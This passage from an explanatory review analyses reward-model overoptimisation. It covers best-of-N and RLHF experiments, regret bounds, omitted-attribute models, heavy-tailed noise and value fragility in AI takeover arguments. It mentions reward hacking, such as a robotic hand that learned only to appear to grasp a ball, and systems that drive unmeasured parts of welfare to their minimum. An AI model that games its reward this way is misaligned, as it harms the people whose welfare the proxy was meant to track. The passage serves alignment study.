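Earlier work left unclear how the amount of data changes the curve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The argument assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, whose expected reward is therefore the mean. A policy can thus do no better than pick the best of 2M draws, which is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The KL limit also caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. Raising K far above log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

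Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. Each reward model then chose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the peak average gold reward across all values of N. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M.

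If the trend continued, further improvement would require far more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by about 1.02, and the next equal step would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. The exact form of the trend is uncertain, however. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and under that law the next step would require 150 million comparisons. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The experiment used no human labels, and its tests selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

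#### Checking against known answers

Reward models can be tested on mathematics problems without a gold model, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Huang and colleagues drew responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used four reward models to select from 8,192 of them. The tests were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and the harder problems in MATH. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single response from Phi-3-Mini. The pessimistic method is their χ²-based algorithm.

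| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-8,192 | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.61 | +0.87 | −5.61 | +3.32 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.10 | +5.61 | +7.57 | +15.36 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.12 | +12.03 | +25.41 | +41.74 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.12 | +12.44 | +16.20 | +21.72 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers to the arithmetic problems gave worse results than taking the first answer. The pessimistic method avoided that loss, but it gained nothing with the two strongest reward models, and many of the differences between the methods are not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also chose the best penalty for the pessimistic method while fixing best-of-N at 8,192 answers. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that optimising too far is harmful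 than that the pessimistic method beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

#### Nine ways of training against one reward model

Wang and colleagues trained policies instead of selecting responses. Each policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and the learned reward agreed with a larger, held-out gold model on 85.7% of pairs. They ran each of nine methods with five random seeds and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. Their own method, DRRO, aims to minimise worst-case regret, while DRO maximises worst-case value. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gains are relative to the initial policy.

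| Method | Peak gold gain | Learned-reward gain at that point | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft version with a growing error budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
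| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM, a different way to train the reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

DRO, the standard robust method, did worse than plain PPO, which supports the argument that guarding against low value can be too cautious. The evidence for DRRO is more mixed, because its hard version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did worse than GRPO. DRRO's advantage therefore depends on how it approximates its theory. Wang and colleagues also used gold scores to calibrate the error budget and tune other settings, though never to update the policy. A developer without a trustworthy gold evaluator would have to choose these settings some other way, and could not tell when the gold score had peaked and training should stop.

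The KL divergences are far too large for the coverage bounds to certify any of these runs. The coefficient C is always at least e raised to the KL divergence, so every policy in the table has a multiplier √C above 800,000 relative to its starting point. Yet all nine policies scored higher on the gold reward than their starting point did. The actual errors must have been much less harmful than the worst ones the bounds allow, but we know this only from the gold scores, which were available only after training.

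### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. This accuracy weights every pair equally, but the result of optimisation depends mostly on which response gets the top score.

Suppose 100 responses are worth 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. One reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst response first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98%. A second model sorts the responses correctly into ten groups of ten but reverses the order within each group, which gives 450 wrong pairs and an accuracy of 91%. A system that always sends the top-scoring response loses 0.99 with the more accurate model and 0.09 with the less accurate one.

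The experiments suggest that better reward models usually help, with exceptions. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. However, their models all learned from one gold model and differed mainly in size and amount of data, so they may have made similar errors. In the results from Huang and colleagues, ARMO-RM does slightly better than LLAMA-RM on GSM8K, but its improvement on MATH is only about half as large. A ranking of reward models on one kind of prompt may therefore not hold on another. Wang and colleagues also note that accuracy alone does not determine the result of training.

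A more direct test is to select the draft that each candidate reward model scores highest from the same large set, and label only the selected drafts. In the example with 100 responses, a labeller would see one response worth 0.01 and one worth 0.91. The test still covers only responses among the drafts, and a trained policy may produce others.

### The gold model has errors too

All the gold-model experiments measure the distance from the learned reward Û to the gold reward G. Welfare depends on the distance to U, which has another part:

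Û − U = (Û − G) + (G − U).

Applying the same split to the comparison between the chosen policy π̂ and a comparator π* gives

regret in welfare = regret in gold reward + E_π̂[G − U] − E_π*[G − U].

Suppose the gold model had learned from the same labellers as the learned reward in the ibuprofen example and gave the same scores, 0.75 to the careful response and 0.77 to the reassuring one. An experiment comparing the two models would find no reward error, and it would score the reassuring response 0.02 higher than the careful one. But the gold model overrates the reassuring response by 0.05 and underrates the careful one by 0.05, so the true regret from sending the reassuring response is −0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.08.

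Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. One of their examples is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They also warn that reward models tend to be correlated, and comparing a model with a gold model won't reveal errors the two share. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the learned reward and the gold model are both DeBERTa-v3 models, differing in size, which makes shared errors more likely.

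Checking answers against a key avoids this problem for arithmetic, but a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a student who wanted to understand the method may gain little from it. Using human raters instead of the gold model removes its modelling errors but leaves the raters' own. In an audit of the ibuprofen assistant, raters swayed by a reassuring tone would approve the response that omits a warning sign.

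## Whether mistakes about human welfare are small everywhere

The 2ε bound assumes that the reward model's error is at most ε on every outcome the system could bring about. Tests on samples cannot establish this, so anyone who relies on the bound needs other grounds for believing it. Those grounds must be stronger when ε has to be smaller.

### How much error is tolerable

Suppose the best outcome within a powerful system's reach has a welfare of 0.9, today's world is at 0.6, and a catastrophe would be at 0.1. A system that caused the catastrophe would have a regret of 0.8. Regret can't exceed 2ε, so an error below 0.4 on every outcome rules the catastrophe out. Ruling out everything worse than today requires a regret below 0.3, which means an error below 0.15.

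The first of these limits is very loose. A reward model with errors of up to 0.39 could score today's world at 0.99 and the best outcome at 0.51, reversing their order. But it could not score the catastrophe above 0.49, so the system would still avoid it.

The limits tighten if the best outcome is only slightly better than today. If its welfare were 0.65 instead of 0.9, the error would have to be below 0.025 to guarantee an outcome better than today's. An analyst can avoid this dependence on the best outcome by using today's world as the comparator, provided the system could leave the world as it is. People know today's world better than any other, so the learned reward might underrate it by at most 0.05. The system would then choose an outcome that scores at least 0.55, and the catastrophe could reach that score only if the reward model overrated it by at least 0.45.

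The premise is hard to satisfy because it requires the error to be small on every outcome the system can bring about. A reward model might be within 0.05 of true welfare on every outcome people have judged and still overrate by 0.5 an outcome nobody has imagined. A more capable system can also bring about more outcomes, so the same reward model may have a small ε when a weak system maximises it and a large one when a strong system does.

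### Approximation and generalisation

Some AI safety researchers accept the 2ε bound but argue that it misses what usually goes wrong when people optimise for a measure. In their view, Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation, because in the standard examples the measure stops being even roughly right once behaviour changes. In one often-told story, British officials offered a reward for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes to collect it. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of success while people hunted wild ones, but it became worthless once there were farms.

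The critics aimed this objection at a geometric account of Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning, which measures the distance between two rewards by the angle between them and gives every state and action equal weight. One of its authors replied that this distance already reflects failures to generalise. A reward for dead snakes and a reward for fewer live snakes score snake hunting similarly but snake farming differently, and equal weighting counts both activities. On this view, in many cases of Goodhart's law, two rewards look close only because people compare them on present behaviour. The author conceded that the theory's quantities are hard to estimate in practice.

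Equal weighting does not fully answer the objection. In the 1,000-state example from Everitt and colleagues, observed and true reward have a correlation of 0.988 across all states, yet an agent that maximises observed reward loses nearly all the true reward it could have earned. Another participant in the exchange made the similar point that two reward functions can agree on a vast number of improbable outcomes and disagree on the few that matter.

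The largest error over all feasible outcomes cannot hide a disagreement in this way. If the outcomes include snake farming, the reward for dead snakes has a large ε, so its failure to generalise is also a failure to approximate. The two sides then agree about the mathematics but dispute whether anyone could have good evidence that a learned reward will stay accurate in conditions nobody has seen.

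A related question is whether maximising any imperfect utility function would be disastrous. One person who regards alignment as very hard replies that a function that differed only negligibly from humanity's on every outcome would be worth maximising immediately, because the loss would be tiny and time is short. But this person also holds that nobody knows how to specify such a function, or even one whose correlation with humanity's values exceeds 0.5.

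### When the learned reward omits part of welfare

A learned reward may fail in new conditions because it leaves out something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens then. Their model has four parts:

1. Welfare depends on several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
2. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum.
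3. A person gives the system a reward that depends on only some of the attributes.
4. The system changes the world step by step until this reward is as high as the resources allow.

If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the reward, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. So the reward would not yet be at its maximum.

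One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Welfare is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the reward includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and each starts at 4, so welfare starts at 16. The system can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, which lifts welfare to 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. It then takes resources from diversity and community well-being until both are at zero. Revenue and engagement finish at about 7.1 each, and welfare falls to 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

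The losses can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation drives welfare below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

- **Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable.** Formally, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given welfare form a closed and bounded set, whatever the given level. This holds, for example, when welfare and resource use are both sums over the attributes, every increase in an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit, and the welfare gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.
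- **An omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.** How low depends on the level of welfare in question.

#### Why this is compatible with the 2ε bound

A reward that ignores an attribute gives the same score to two outcomes that differ only in that attribute. If their welfare differs by D, the score must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. If the omitted attribute can fall without limit, ε is unlimited and the bound permits an unlimited loss.

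*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of this model, includes an example that lets us track both quantities. Welfare is happiness x plus beauty y, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Welfare is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are each about 3.32. The system maximises happiness alone. Neth sets both minimums at zero. In the lower rows of the table below, beauty can fall below zero but happiness cannot.

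| Lowest possible beauty | Final welfare | Regret | 2ε | Regret as a share of the feasible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 4.25 | 36% |
| −10 | −5.68 | 12.32 | 14.25 | 74% |
| −100 | −95.68 | 102.32 | 104.25 | 96% |

The bound holds in every row, but the error ε grows with the welfare loss. On a scale from the worst feasible outcome to the best, ε approaches 0.5, where the bound no longer rules out any outcome.

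This gives a way to test the premise without knowing the whole welfare function. In the earlier example, keeping welfare above today's level required an error below 0.15. An error that small is possible only if no omitted attribute could change welfare by 0.3 or more on its own.

#### Omitting an attribute and misjudging its weight

The result depends on the reward ignoring an attribute completely. Suppose instead that the reward includes both attributes but their weights are each off by 20%, so the system maximises 0.8 times happiness plus 1.2 times beauty. It chooses a happiness of 3 and a beauty of about 3.58. The regret is 0.06, which is less than 1% of the range when both minimums are zero and far less than the regret from leaving beauty out.

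Even a very small weight on beauty can prevent most of the damage. If beauty can fall to −100 and the reward gives it one hundredth of the weight of happiness, the system stops lowering it at about −2.3. Regret is then 4.7 instead of 102.3, or about 4% of the range instead of 96%. The small weight works here because each additional unit of happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. If the system could always exchange one unit of beauty for one of happiness, it would still lower beauty to −100.

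A reward model trained on human comparisons probably gives some weight to everything that labellers notice. The concern is therefore that it omits effects labellers cannot see from a response, such as harm to other people or harm that appears years later.

### Objections to the omitted-attributes argument

Neth accepts that maximising an incomplete measure is often harmful but thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are wrong about the conditions under which it is. The first condition alone does not imply that anyone ends up worse off. In the example with happiness and beauty, suppose the world starts with 2 units of each and neither can fall below zero. Maximising happiness raises welfare from 4 to 4.25, because beauty reaches its minimum before the damage outweighs the gain.

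This objection does not refute the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low minimum as a separate condition. It does count against their broader claim that optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. Regret is still large, though, since the system ends 0.25 above the starting point but 2.40 below the best state.

Neth also objects that the closed-and-bounded condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Optimising a measure can surely cause harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. This objection is right, and it matters for regret bounds because welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 always has a lower limit, so the theorem about arbitrarily low welfare cannot apply. The corresponding result on that scale is the pattern in the table, where the loss approaches the whole range.

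Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest welfare, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today.

Minimal Balance guarantees that regret is positive, because maximising the incomplete reward drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Actual Balance guarantees that the system eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for having no significant ones.

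Actual Balance is plausible for an attribute as important as community well-being, but much less plausible for a minor one. Anyone who accepts it must reject the premise that mistakes about welfare are small everywhere, which would keep the system above today's world. If welfare is 0.9 in the best outcome and 0.6 today, the system can end below today's level only if there is an error of more than 0.15 somewhere.

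Neither condition shows how large the loss is, because both depend only on how welfare ranks the outcomes. Neth regards this as an advantage because it requires fewer assumptions about how to measure value, but a regret bound needs the size of the loss. Suppose welfare is an S-shaped function of happiness plus beauty that levels off near 0 and 1, Neth's own example of a function with a lower limit. The ranking of outcomes and the system's choice stay the same, but the loss from maximising happiness falls from 36% of the feasible range to about 2.6%, because both outcomes now lie on the flat upper part of the curve.

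Neth acknowledges that these results describe where optimisation ends but don't show how soon the harm begins. In the model, the system also controls every attribute. In practice, other people and events may prevent it from driving an attribute to its minimum, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

#### Restricting what the system can change

A developer can make the premise easier to satisfy by reducing the number of outcomes it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that keeps every omitted attribute at its current level. If its reward equals true welfare with those attributes held fixed, it is exactly right on every outcome the system can reach, so ε is zero. In the recommendation example, the system would stop at a total of 19.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this restriction to be hard to implement because it has to protect a large set of attributes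 that nobody has listed.

They also consider letting people replace the reward at regular intervals. According to the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), this cannot guarantee any benefit in the worst case. The system might raise an included attribute slightly while sharply lowering an omitted one, so the only plan certain to avoid a loss is to switch the system off immediately. The supplement contains a better result for a system that never needlessly lowers omitted attributes. If the reward covers the attributes that currently add most to welfare per unit of resources, any gain in reward is also a gain in welfare, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

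Neth points out that choosing those attributes requires measuring how much each one contributes to welfare, which is what people were unable to do originally. A less demanding plan, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop whenever true welfare starts to fall and then look for a better reward. But people would have to notice the decline in time, and some effects of optimisation may be delayed or hard to attribute.

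### Treating the error as noise

The error may also have no cause that an analyst could name. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the true goal plus random noise. Someone draws many candidates and keeps only a small share with the highest measure. As that share shrinks, the effect on the goal depends on how heavy-tailed the noise is. In the cases below, the noise is independent of the goal.

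| Goal | Noise | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The average goal rises and then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The average goal rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Goal and measure become almost perfectly correlated among the top candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Goal and measure become negatively correlated among the top candidates |

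With exponential noise, raising the threshold eventually reduces every candidate's chance of selection by the same factor, so the mix of selected candidates stops changing. If the noise averages 0.05, the selected candidates' average goal levels off at 0.95. With power-law noise, a very high measure is almost always due to the noise, so the selected candidates are hardly better than a random draw. Kwa and colleagues also proved this for sufficiently heavy-tailed errors.

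All these kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large, so ε is infinite and the 2ε bound gives no guarantee in any row, even the first, where nothing goes wrong.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.99, selecting fewer than 14% of candidates may do harm, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is stricter than necessary when the goal is uniformly distributed and the noise is small and follows a power law. The average goal value of the selected candidates then peaks when the share selected equals the noise's standard deviation, which is about 4% at a correlation of 0.99. Even so, a correlation that looks excellent may not be enough for very strict selection.

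#### When the noise depends on the goal

Errors in a learned reward are unlikely to be independent of welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If goal and noise are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then at high thresholds m the average goal is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They prove that the goal keeps rising if its variance exceeds that of the noise, however the two are related. They call this case "benign", although the correlation between measure and goal still falls to zero among the top candidates. If the noise has the larger variance, harm can occur even with normal distributions. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra unit of the measure lowers the goal by a quarter of a unit.

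Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which selection lowers the average goal more when the noise has a thinner tail. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the noise tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. If the probability of noise above x falls as 1/x^1.5, selecting candidates with a measure above 100 brings the average goal down to about 0.001. If it falls faster, as 1/x², the average goal drops to about 0.0001. Extreme noise is rarer with the thinner tail, so its occurrence is stronger evidence that the goal is near zero.

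The harm can even be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance whatever the goal's value, but has a thicker tail when that value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, it increasingly favours the worst candidates, and the average value of the goal among those selected falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that thick tails arise when a system changes the people it serves. In their simulation, a recommender learns from users whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the measure of their satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and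 Hoang caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a developer who selects one version from a large number can lose 98% of the available value even when the overall correlation is high.

### How fragile human values are

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith thinks this idea is the basis for a common assumption that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would require extreme precision.

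Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a slight difference. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, which barely changes its description but produces the worst possible outcome. The essay replies that small changes usually have small effects, for instance when values take the form of a convex loss function. The minus sign is a small change only in the description. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changes the best outcome's score from 1 to 0, the largest possible error.

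Human values are not fragile if a "slightly different" value function is one that differs from them by at most ε on every outcome. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* calls a value function catastrophic for human values if every optimiser that maximises it with ever more power eventually pushes human value below some level and keeps it there. If the best outcome has a human welfare of 0.9, an optimiser that nearly maximises a function within 0.1 of human welfare everywhere could not push welfare much below 0.7.

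The best argument for optimism starts from the fact that an error below 0.4 was enough to avoid the catastrophe. People who disagree about a great deal would still agree that human extinction or mass suffering is far worse than the present, so a reward model trained on a wide range of human judgements has a good chance of learning this too. It will probably also give at least some weight to most of what people value, and doing so prevented nearly all the loss in the example with happiness and beauty. The argument doesn't require the reward model to be right about which of two good futures is better.

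The strongest objection to the claim that these mistakes are small everywhere is that these judgements all concern outcomes people can already picture. A single overrated outcome is enough to mislead an optimiser. That outcome might satisfy every description of a good life in the training data but lack something nobody thought to mention because it had never been absent. If the missing attribute is worth 0.3 or more, the result is no longer guaranteed to be better than today's world.

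In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) take the pessimistic argument further. They argue that no trained model satisfies its objective exactly, because its capacity, data and computing time are limited, and that nobody can state human intentions exactly. Without a mathematical description of the resulting errors, nobody can distinguish them from errors that cause severe harm under strong optimisation. They conclude that severe harm is plausibly the default, that nobody can predict where it will begin, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

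The first step of this argument shows only that the error is not zero, and an error of 0.01 everywhere reduces true welfare by at most 0.02. Ignorance about the errors does not make the severe case the default either, since outcomes in the models of goal plus noise range from steady improvement to unlimited harm. The claim about where harm begins is harder to dismiss, because both ε and the tail of the noise depend on rare or unfamiliar outcomes, and good results on familiar ones are little evidence about either.

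Differences between people's values suggest how large the errors could be. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* observes that a utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more control over the future, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a terrible loss.

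Suppose the utilitarian scores the world of pleasure-producing systems at 0.95 and the Christian scores it at 0.05. Any single score must then be wrong by at least 0.45 according to one of them, which is more than the error of 0.4 that ruled out the catastrophe. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people might largely agree about good outcomes after extensive reflection. A learned reward could then be close to everyone's considered values, but its developers would have to train it on judgements that most people have not yet formed.
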